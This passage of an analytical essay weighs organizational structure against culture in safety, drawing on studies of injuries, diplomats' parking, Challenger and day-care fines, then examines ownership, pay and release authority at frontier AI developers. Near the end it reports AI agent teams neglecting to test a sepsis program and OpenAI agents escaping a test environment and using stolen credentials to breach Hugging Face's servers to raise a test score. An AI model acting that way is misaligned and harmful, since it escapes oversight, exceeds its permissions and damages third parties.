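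Injuries can also change the safety climate, because an injured worker has good reason to doubt that managers care about safety. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries* describes interviews with 1,203 construction workers in Ethiopia. The odds of an injury were 53 per cent higher among workers who gave the climate a low rating, after allowing for other differences. But the workers rated the climate in early 2023 and reported injuries from the previous twelve months, so the injuries came first and may have lowered the ratings.

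Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found in a meta-analysis, *Safety Climate and Injuries*, that injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. Both effects may be real, since people who conclude that managers don't care may become careless themselves. But the association between climate and injuries overstates how much a better climate would reduce injuries, and pooling more studies with the same flaw would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

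### Parking without penalties

Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking tickets. In about five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million in fines. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used these tickets to compare officials from 149 countries, all working in the same city under the same rules. None faced a penalty, so if only penalties mattered, they should all have parked wherever they liked.

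They behaved very differently. The table gives the average number of unpaid tickets per diplomat per year for a few countries, before and after the city began to enforce the rules.

| | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Norway | 0 | 0 |

Diplomats from countries that experts and investors rated as more corrupt generally had more unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel estimated that moving from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's would cut violations by about 80 per cent. Kuwait was an exception, with the worst record despite a fairly good rating.

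Wealth doesn't explain the pattern, because it held among countries with similar incomes. It also held for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN, when diplomats were unlikely to be working. Some governments may have punished offenders at home, which would be a hidden structural incentive, but Fisman and Miguel found little sign of this.

In October 2002 the city gained the power to take diplomatic plates away from cars with three or more unpaid tickets, and violations fell by more than 98 per cent. Countries with high corruption still had proportionally more tickets than others, but the numbers were now so small that culture, which had made a great difference while there were no penalties, made very little.

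The norms themselves also seem to have changed. Diplomats got more tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was largest among those from countries with little corruption. Nearly all of that group's increase came before enforcement began. They apparently learned that breaking the rules had no consequences, which supports the claim that structure shapes culture.

Conduct that supervisors can't see, such as an engineer's decision not to mention a doubt, may depend a lot on the norms people bring with them, as diplomats' parking violations did in New York before the city stepped up enforcement in 2002.

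### Bankers and coin tosses

Countries differ in many ways besides their norms, so an experiment that assigned people to a culture at random would be more convincing. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal came close by varying how much bankers were thinking about their work. According to a summary from the University of Zurich (2014), they recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly assigned them to answer questions about either their jobs or their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin in private and reported the results, knowing that they could earn up to $200 by lying. The researchers couldn't identify individual liars, but they could tell when a group reported too many winning tosses to be plausible.

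The bankers who had answered questions about leisure were honest on average, while those who had answered questions about work were significantly less honest. A similar experiment with 133 people from other industries found no such effect.

Maréchal told Scientific American, in *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, that the key question was whether banking makes people dishonest or attracts people who already are. The leisure group's honesty suggests that attraction isn't the whole explanation. The bank's bonus scheme may have created the norms, but it didn't apply to the coin tosses, which paid both groups the same.

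Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo did not reproduce this finding when they repeated the experiment with 768 bankers, and with people from other professions, in the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and Europe. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that thinking about work made no significant difference to the bankers' honesty. Among Asia-Pacific bankers who didn't know of the earlier research, those asked about work reported an average of 5.3 wins in ten tosses, and those asked about leisure reported 5.2.

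The new study had its own problems. In the Middle East, the questions about work may not have made people think about banking at all. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, checked this by asking people to complete words. Of the 71 bankers who had answered questions about work, only two turned "_ _ock" into "stock", while 47 wrote "clock". In addition, 25 of the 27 institutions the researchers approached refused to take part. The two that agreed, both commercial banks, may have been confident that they had nothing to hide.

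The original result could have been luck, or it could be true of some banks and not others. Either way, it only weakly supports the idea that banking culture in general makes people dishonest.

### Firms with their own languages

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer created small cultures in a laboratory. They gave pairs of students the same 16 pictures of people in offices. One student, the manager, described eight of them so that the other, the employee, could pick them out in the right order. Both earned more if they finished quickly.

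At first the descriptions were long, and the average pair took 249 seconds. By the twentieth round the average had fallen to 48 seconds because each pair had invented its own shorthand. One pair began with a detailed account of two men and a woman looking at charts on computers, and ended up calling the picture "PowerPoint". Another pair named a picture after a professor who looked like someone in it.

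The experimenters then merged pairs by giving the manager from one pair a second employee from another. Pay still depended on speed, but the average time jumped to 130 seconds. Over the first five rounds after the merger it was 111 seconds, compared with 52 in the last five before it, and all 11 merged firms got slower. The larger group size wasn't the reason, because groups that had three people from the start learned as quickly as the pairs.

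The participants could win money for predicting the merged firms' speed, but 33 of 43 predictions were too optimistic. Afterwards they tended to blame people from the other firm instead of the difference in language.

This is good evidence that groups with identical incentives can develop different habits, and that these habits affect performance. But a shared vocabulary is a very small part of culture. Everyone in the experiment wanted the same result, so nobody had to choose between the group's habits and their own interests. The merged firms also recovered most of their speed within ten rounds, which suggests that people give up a convention fairly quickly when they are paid to and can see that it isn't working.

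### Why silence and reporting can both last

Weber and Camerer cite the economist David Kreps, who argued in 1990 that culture matters where people could settle on more than one stable pattern of behaviour. Economists call such a pattern an equilibrium, meaning nobody would gain by being the only one to change. In many countries, for example, people drive on the right because everyone else does.

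The same may be true of reporting danger. Suppose each member of a maintenance crew can report safety concerns or keep quiet. Keeping quiet pays 0. Reporting pays

−1 + 3*p*,

where *p* is the share of the others who report. Someone who reports alone loses 1, because managers ignore the report and colleagues resent it. If everyone else reports too, the payoff is 2, because managers have to act and can't single anyone out.

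Universal silence and universal reporting are both stable because nobody wants to be the first to switch, even though everyone prefers universal reporting. The tipping point is *p* = 1/3, where the two choices have equal payoffs. If only a fifth of a crew report, the payoff from reporting is −0.4, so the crew will drift into silence. If half report, the payoff is 0.5, and the others have a reason to join in.

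Two crews with the same pay, rules and managers could end up at opposite extremes in how readily they report leaks because of something that happened years ago. Someone who knew only the structure could not predict which crew reported its leaks.

Suppose the company adds a reward worth *s*, such as money or protection from retaliation, for anyone who reports. The first person to report now gets −1 + *s*. If *s* is more than 1, reporting is worthwhile even when nobody else does it, and silence is no longer stable. A reward of 0.5 would lower the tipping point to a sixth of the crew, but nobody in a completely silent crew would gain by going first. Some formal changes, such as the Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in English hospitals, have disappointed people, possibly because they helped too little to get the first person to report.

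A large reward might not need to be permanent. Once more than a third of the crew report, the company could withdraw it and reporting would continue. An observer who arrived later would see good reporting with no special incentive and might credit the culture, which would be partly right.

Urging people to report can also work in this model. If a trusted manager convinces the crew that at least half of them will report, reporting becomes worthwhile for each of them, and the prediction comes true without any change in pay. But the manager has to convince enough of them at the same time. Posters seem unlikely to do that where people have watched colleagues get into trouble for reporting.

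Culture can decide the outcome only when the payoffs allow more than one. If a lone reporter lost 4 instead of 1, the payoff from reporting would be −1 even when everyone did it, and silence would be the only stable outcome. Talking to people about openness would then not help unless it changed what happened to those who spoke up.

The model's numbers are invented, and real workers can only guess how many of their colleagues report. Silbey's view that culture emerges from everyday practice fits the model, where history matters, but a large enough reward could still change the culture.

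### The decision to launch *Challenger*

Incentives might explain why someone takes a risk they know about, but they explain less when people sincerely believe the risk is small. Vaughan made this argument about *Challenger* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules. She had begun by looking for evidence for a common explanation of the accident, that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

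After a flight in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had damaged one of the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage, decided that the seal had enough margin, and went on flying. When later flights produced more damage, they repeated the process, and each time they accepted a wider range of damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Nobody had to hide anything, because the analyses went through formal reviews.

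On the evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, the booster engineers recommended against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature of any previous flight. The worst booster leak had occurred on that 53-degree flight, but another had occurred at 75 degrees, so the record did not show a clear link with cold. NASA expected engineers to support their arguments with numbers, and by that standard their case was weak. The engineers' managers withdrew the recommendation, and all seven crew members died the next morning.

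In Vaughan's account, the people involved were following norms they had shared for years, including norms about what counted as a good engineering argument. A safety bonus would have made little difference to managers who already thought the seals were safe. It is also hard to see what they could have gained that was worth the loss of a shuttle.

Calculation and habit can work together, though. A manager may accept a risk to keep a launch on schedule, but only after years of successful flights have made the risk look tiny.

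Vaughan also argued that structure did much to create the norms. NASA had promised frequent flights on a limited budget, and people came to treat the resulting pressure as a normal part of the job. NASA also divided the work among so many offices and contractors that few people saw the whole history of the seals. In the *Challenger* case, then, structure helped create a culture that had effects of its own. But this is a single case, which Vaughan reconstructed knowing how it ended, and it can't show how much difference structure and culture each made.

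### When a fine makes things worse

So far, strong penalties seem to overpower culture, but weak ones may damage a useful norm. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind with the children when parents arrived late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

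The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

| | Before the fine | While it applied | After it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. A possible explanation is crowding out, in which a payment or penalty weakens people's other reasons for behaving well. For example, a parent might value another half-hour at work at 12 shekels but be willing to give up 15 to avoid the guilt of keeping the teacher waiting. That parent arrives on time. If a fine of 10 shekels replaces the guilt, the parent gains more from staying at work than the fine takes away. If the centre then drops the fine and the guilt doesn't return, the parent has neither reason to arrive on time.

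Gneezy and Rustichini suggest another explanation. The contract with parents didn't specify what would happen if they were late, so they may have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic. When the centre introduced a small fine, they learned that this was the worst they could expect. In that case, the fine reduced their fear of the consequences without weakening any sense of obligation.

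*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres and again found that lateness increased after the fine was introduced, then rose further when it ended. But when other researchers described a similar fine in online surveys, respondents said it would make them less likely to be late. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the disagreement is a reason not to expect crowding out everywhere.

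Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped parents from coming late, just as losing their license plates stopped diplomats from parking illegally. The danger is with small penalties for things people already feel they shouldn't do. If a refinery charged a unit's budget $500 for each overdue inspection, a manager who used to be embarrassed by overdue inspections might start to see them as a reasonable expense.

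### Feedback for supervisors

A randomized trial is the best way to find out whether a change at work improves both climate and safety, but very few have been done. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a 2022 systematic review, includes only one randomized trial on safety climate, by Dov Zohar, who introduced the concept. It includes no studies of any kind on changing safety culture.

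Zohar's trial, published in 2002, concerned how supervisors treated their workers. Researchers regularly asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisors and calculated how often safety came up. Supervisors in the experimental groups received the results every week. Their managers also saw the results and used them to make clear that safety was a priority. Supervisors in these groups began to talk about safety more often, while those in the control groups did not. Minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and climate scores improved.

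The trial supports the structural view, because a new performance measure changed what supervisors did and workers' perceptions then followed, in the order Hopkins's causal chain predicts. But nobody received a bonus for the change, so a manager's approval may have been enough. The trial can't show whether the better climate helped prevent injuries, since workers could have been safer just because supervisors reminded them to be careful. It also didn't cover major accidents.

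### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can never hold people's values completely fixed while they change an organization, but they can come much closer with AI agents, because every member of a team can be a copy of the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

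Sometimes a single agent wrote the whole program, and sometimes a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. With the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to try to fix it if they found it was missing patients. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

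Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. It raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, slightly more than using a single agent did. Adding a written safety specification from the manager brought the increase to 32 points. The same combination was the most reliable remedy in a second task, recommending news articles, but diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there.

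The same model therefore behaved quite differently depending on its role, as a believer in structure would expect. But the result transfers only weakly to people. The agents had no careers to protect and no history with their colleagues, and each team lasted for one job, so it had little chance to develop a culture that could resist the change. Developers also train models to follow instructions, so a sentence that makes an agent the safety lead probably affects it much more than a new job title affects an engineer whose boss still cares mainly about the schedule.

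Even in this setting, the written specification on its own raised the share of cases caught by 15 percentage points, without giving any agent more authority. The agents did not test the program more often, but they seem to have made more cautious decisions within their own parts of it.

### Which claims survive

There is good evidence that structure causes culture. Diplomats parked illegally more often the longer they went unpunished, and workers' views of safety improved after their supervisors got regular feedback. But this evidence doesn't show that structure is always the main cause. The pairs in the laboratory developed different languages under identical incentives, and diplomats arrived in New York with habits that the city had not created.

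Culture can help predict behavior even for someone who already knows the structure. Knowing that diplomats had immunity would not have helped anyone guess that Egypt's would each collect 141 parking tickets a year and Norway's none. Culture adds almost nothing when penalties are large and breaches are easy to see, but the lapses that lead to major accidents are often hard to see.

Changing structure probably works better than exhortation when the change is large and somebody enforces it. No study described here compares the two directly in a hazardous industry, so this conclusion rests on combining results from very different settings. The day-care fines suggest that a small structural change can be worse than none. An organization that wants people to report danger would do better to make reporting clearly safe and worthwhile for the first person who tries it than to offer a token reward.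 It may then need to persuade everyone else that the change is real.

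## Ownership, pay and control at frontier AI developers

At BP and NASA, the managers who decided how much risk to accept were also under pressure to cut costs or meet a schedule. Two frontier AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have tried to avoid this conflict through unusual forms of ownership. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of its board, and a non-profit foundation chooses all of OpenAI's. But both companies pay their staff partly in shares and have raised very large sums from investors, so most of the people they depend on gain from rapid growth.

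### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the company works. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it several times before its shares began trading on 19 November. The company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and against its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legally protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't require them to do so. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance, so the victims of an accident could not sue them for breaching this duty.

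In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains how Anthropic's five classes of stock separate financial interests from voting power.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9 per cent of the general vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
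| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |

The board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the founders' single share carries a majority of the votes for the other three. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote that share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to their holding company for 90 days.

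The trust has places for five trustees, who get no shares in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. One place was empty when the company listed. The four trustees at the time were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

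Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees must give a committee of Anthropic's board advance notice of new appointments. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. That control was itself meant to make the board independent.

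The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October, when one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others. Anthropic may have changed the tie-breaking rule when it listed its shares, but a vacancy would still leave the trust without a majority.

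When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can now do so. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

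Such a provision is reasonable, since trustees who appoint each other could make serious mistakes and nobody else could otherwise remove them. It also keeps outside investors from abolishing the trust on their own. But employees who also own ordinary shares would lose money if the trust slowed the company down. The trust would be weakest if it blocked a profitable model that most of the staff considered safe.

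### What Anthropic pays its executives for

Dario Amodei received $18 million in 2025 and Daniela Amodei $16.4 million, mostly in stock and options, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. In 2026 each received about 2.9 million restricted stock units, which are shares the company promises to hand over in stages. At the offering price of $83 a share, each person's units would be worth about $240 million.

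The siblings get the shares if they stay at the company and it goes public. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, describes the same conditions, and neither article mentions a safety condition. On this evidence, Anthropic gives safety less formal weight in executive pay than BP's Texas City refinery gave it in staff bonuses.

That comparison is a little unfair, because BP also paid people directly for cutting costs. Anthropic's executives don't appear to get a bonus for revenue or for releasing models on time, so they aren't paid specifically for one easily measured task at the expense of safety. But the price of shares depends on what investors value, and investors can see a quarter's revenue much more easily than a small change in the chance of a catastrophe.

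### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. OpenAI later argued that it needed ordinary shares to raise enough money, and in October 2025 it turned the arm into a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint and remove every director. In agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI also accepted that its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

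OpenAI's foundation has more power over the company's board than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's, but it also has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, because slower growth would leave it with less money to give away. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, however, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

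Altman received no shares in the restructuring. OpenAI has published much less about pay than Anthropic, which had to disclose it to list its shares. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. A listing would require similar disclosure, but it would also give OpenAI a share price that fell visibly whenever the company delayed a product.

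### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no equivalent of the trust or the foundation. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15 per cent of the shares. xAI became part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and Musk's shares there carry extra votes.

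A founder with that much control can put safety ahead of profit, or profit ahead of safety, without asking anyone. Alphabet and Meta also earn large profits from advertising, so they can afford to delay a model more easily than a company that sells little besides its models. But a safety specialist at either company who disagrees with the founders has no independent body to appeal to.

Musk's pay is an extreme case of a convex payoff. Gerut reports that SpaceX granted Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards before listing in June 2026. Both awards depend on the company's market value, and one also requires a human colony on Mars. The shares could be worth $650 billion or more if Musk reaches the goals, and nothing if SpaceX falls short. Musk would lose as much of the award if a failure left SpaceX slightly below a target as if it destroyed the company, though Musk's existing shares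 would lose far more value if the company were destroyed.

### What founders, staff and investors stand to lose

Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, so the offering price valued it at about $1.4 trillion. Its owners could lose that much, so limited liability distorts their decisions only when an accident could do more harm than the company is worth.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss to society is $10 billion, but shareholders can lose at most $1.4 trillion, for an expected loss of $1.4 billion. They would have no financial reason to pay for a $5 billion safeguard that removed the risk, even though it would save society an expected $10 billion.

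The theory of capped losses works less well for the very worst outcomes. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and an accident that killed everyone would kill the shareholders too. The theory fits disasters that cost more than the company can pay but leave its owners alive, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with a model's help. Competition may better explain why people would risk their own lives. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI, and someone who thinks a rival will take the risk anyway may see little point in holding back.

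Staff may have a financial reason to favour releasing a model even though a disaster would reduce the value of their shares. For example, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $250,000 if delaying a model were certain to lower the share price by 5 per cent. If releasing it carried a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that lowered the price by 80 per cent, the expected loss would be $40,000. The employee would be better off with a delay only if the chance of disaster were above 6.25 per cent. People with most of their wealth in one company may be more cautious than this calculation implies, because losing much of that wealth would hurt them more than the expected loss reflects. An investor with shares in many companies has less reason to be so cautious.

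OpenAI's old cap on returns reduced investors' incentive to gamble. Suppose an investor put in $10 million and could earn at most $1 billion. One strategy was sure to pay $1 billion, and another had an even chance of paying $4 billion or nothing. The gamble was worth $2 billion on average without the cap and $500 million with it, so the capped investor would choose the safer strategy. But a limit of 100 times the investment was so high that it could affect investors' choices only when extraordinary returns were possible.

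### $895 billion in promises

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts its future leases alone at $417 billion. The company orders computing capacity long before it needs it, so these commitments are partly a bet on how many customers it will have.

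About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, according to Zinner. The company's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, and a full year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, which would not cover these payments, let alone salaries. The company is in no immediate danger, because it had about $131 billion before the listing and raised another $117 billion after costs. Together these would cover about 28 per cent of its total commitments, and the rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

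In Rasmussen's terms, the commitments bring the boundary of economic failure closer. If Anthropic postponed a major model for three months, it would still owe roughly $18 billion for computing during the delay. Older models would keep earning money, but managers would know how much each week of delay cost.

Some of the financing also depends on growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which the published contracts omit. After Google bought $10 billion of shares at the listing, $10 billion of its financing remained available, subject to conditions. Anthropic could therefore lose funding for missing a target when it was already short of money. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42 billion for equipment rent, at 9 per cent interest that Anthropic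 adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying in cash.

These business partners can't vote on most matters. Anthropic (2026) sold $26 billion of Class N stock to seven of them when it listed, and Amazon and Google now own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company. Their influence comes from contractual rights instead, though Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

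Fixed computing bills resemble the debts that Cohn and Wardlaw linked to workplace injuries. They could also lead an AI developer to cut back on testing and security, though this extrapolates from very different workplaces. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to find out whether anyone would still have the authority to pause a release after a missed revenue target. The $117 billion that Anthropic has just raised makes it easier to preserve that authority for now.

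### Pledges, trustees and customers

Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic stock. At the offering price, a founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, of which they would keep about $4 billion. A 10 per cent rise in the share price would add $400 million to their own wealth instead of $2 billion. The pledge weakens the financial motive but hardly removes it, and it isn't legally binding. A founder who cares about the charities also has a reason to want the shares to rise, and may feel more comfortable acting on that reason than on the prospect of personal gain.

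The founders keep their 50.1 per cent of the vote however much they give away. That makes it easier for them to accept a loss for safety, because shareholders can't punish them for it. But shareholders who think the founders are taking too much risk can do little except sell.

Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, which removes one source of bias. But they depend on other people for information, and the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

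Customers can also make safety profitable. Anthropic sells to large businesses, which might leave after a security breach. But Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to disappointing models and a strong competitor, and a company that delays a better model to test it for longer could lose customers in the same way. Customers, meanwhile, have almost no way to notice that a catastrophe has become slightly less likely.

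### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the formal authority to do this. The independent directors held no shares, and investors could not vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. An upcoming sale of employee shares to investors, which valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, was now in doubt. Four days after the board dismissed Altman, he was set to return and most of the directors responsible were leaving.

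The employees had money at stake, but they may have had other reasons for signing. Many admired Altman, and the board never gave them a full explanation. Once most people had signed, anyone who refused risked standing alone. Nobody knows how many would have signed if they had owned no shares.

OpenAI's new board hired a law firm to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about safety or finances. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, later said Altman had repeatedly withheld or misrepresented information, including about safety processes.

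The episode is strong evidence that legal control is fragile when the staff can leave together. A refinery's owners still have the refinery if its workers quit, but OpenAI's directors could have ended up in charge of a company with few employees, while Microsoft had the computers and the right to use OpenAI's technology. The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions, since staff might react differently to a board that stopped a dangerous model and explained why.

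Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024. Microsoft gained the right to observe board meetings but gave it up a few months later. The 2025 restructuring kept the non-profit's power to remove directors, but staff and investors now own most of the company and could presumably exert the same pressure again.

At Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust could also dismiss the chief executive. Employees who objected might not need to threaten to leave if they could join the founders in voting to overrule the trust. A vote would be more orderly than a walkout and might give the trustees time to make their case. Employees could also get their way without giving up their jobs.

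### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

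Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but a threat can work without being carried out. A penalty this large could make silence the only stable outcome, as in the earlier model of a maintenance crew. Because of the secrecy, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees had no complaints or had signed an agreement not to voice them.

Altman also said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that granted such powers and had Altman's signature. OpenAI removed the clause and told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. The company also released former employees from their promises not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual.

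A company can change such a clause quickly and at almost no cost, and the change directly affects what each person risks by speaking. OpenAI's former employees still depended on the company in another way, because shareholders in a private company can often sell their shares only in sales that the company organizes. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would let former employees sell on the same terms as current ones. A stock market listing goes further by letting people sell vested shares without the company's help once any initial restrictions end. Rijo reports that Anthropic employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, but these have no cash value, so they lose only a vote.

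Current employees are in a weaker position because they usually receive their shares over several years and forfeit any they have not yet received if they leave. An employee who objects to a decision and loses their job over it can also lose shares worth more than their salary, whether or not the company is publicly listed.

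## Who can stop or delay a model at frontier AI developers

At NASA, a project that wants to depart from an engineering standard needs approval from an independent technical authority. AI developers mostly put the burden of proof on the people who want to stop or delay a release. Safety specialists test a model and give advice, and an executive who also has to worry about revenue and competitors decides whether to release it.

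### From test to release

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, internal teams and some outside testers measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive, or someone they name, then decides and may reject the recommendation.

OpenAI's board can reverse that decision. Under the 2025 agreements with two attorneys general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, can also halt a release even when the model meets the framework's standards.

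Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has traditionally left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the trust. The officer can presumably block a release by withholding agreement. But Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, is a co-founder with a stake in the company, which makes him far less independent than NASA intends a technical authority to be.

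Google DeepMind has described several internal councils that review models, including a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council. Executives lead both, and it isn't clear whether either could stop a release the chief executive wanted.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Internal teams and outside testers | Internal teams and outside testers | Internal teams and outside testers |
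| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff and outside reviewers | Internal councils |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear |
| Who can overrule | The board and the foundation's safety committee | The board | Presumably Alphabet's leaders |
| Who hears a complaint | An internal channel for raising concerns | The officer, or directors if the complaint is about the officer | Internal channels |

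The complaint channels are mainly for reporting broken rules. A tester who thinks executives followed the rules but misjudged the risk may have nobody to appeal to except the people who made the decision. Directors could step in, but they depend on executives to tell them about the disagreement.

A decision about release can also come too late. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. This did not require a release approval, so a safety body that meets only before release could not have prevented it.

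### The 2026 safety index

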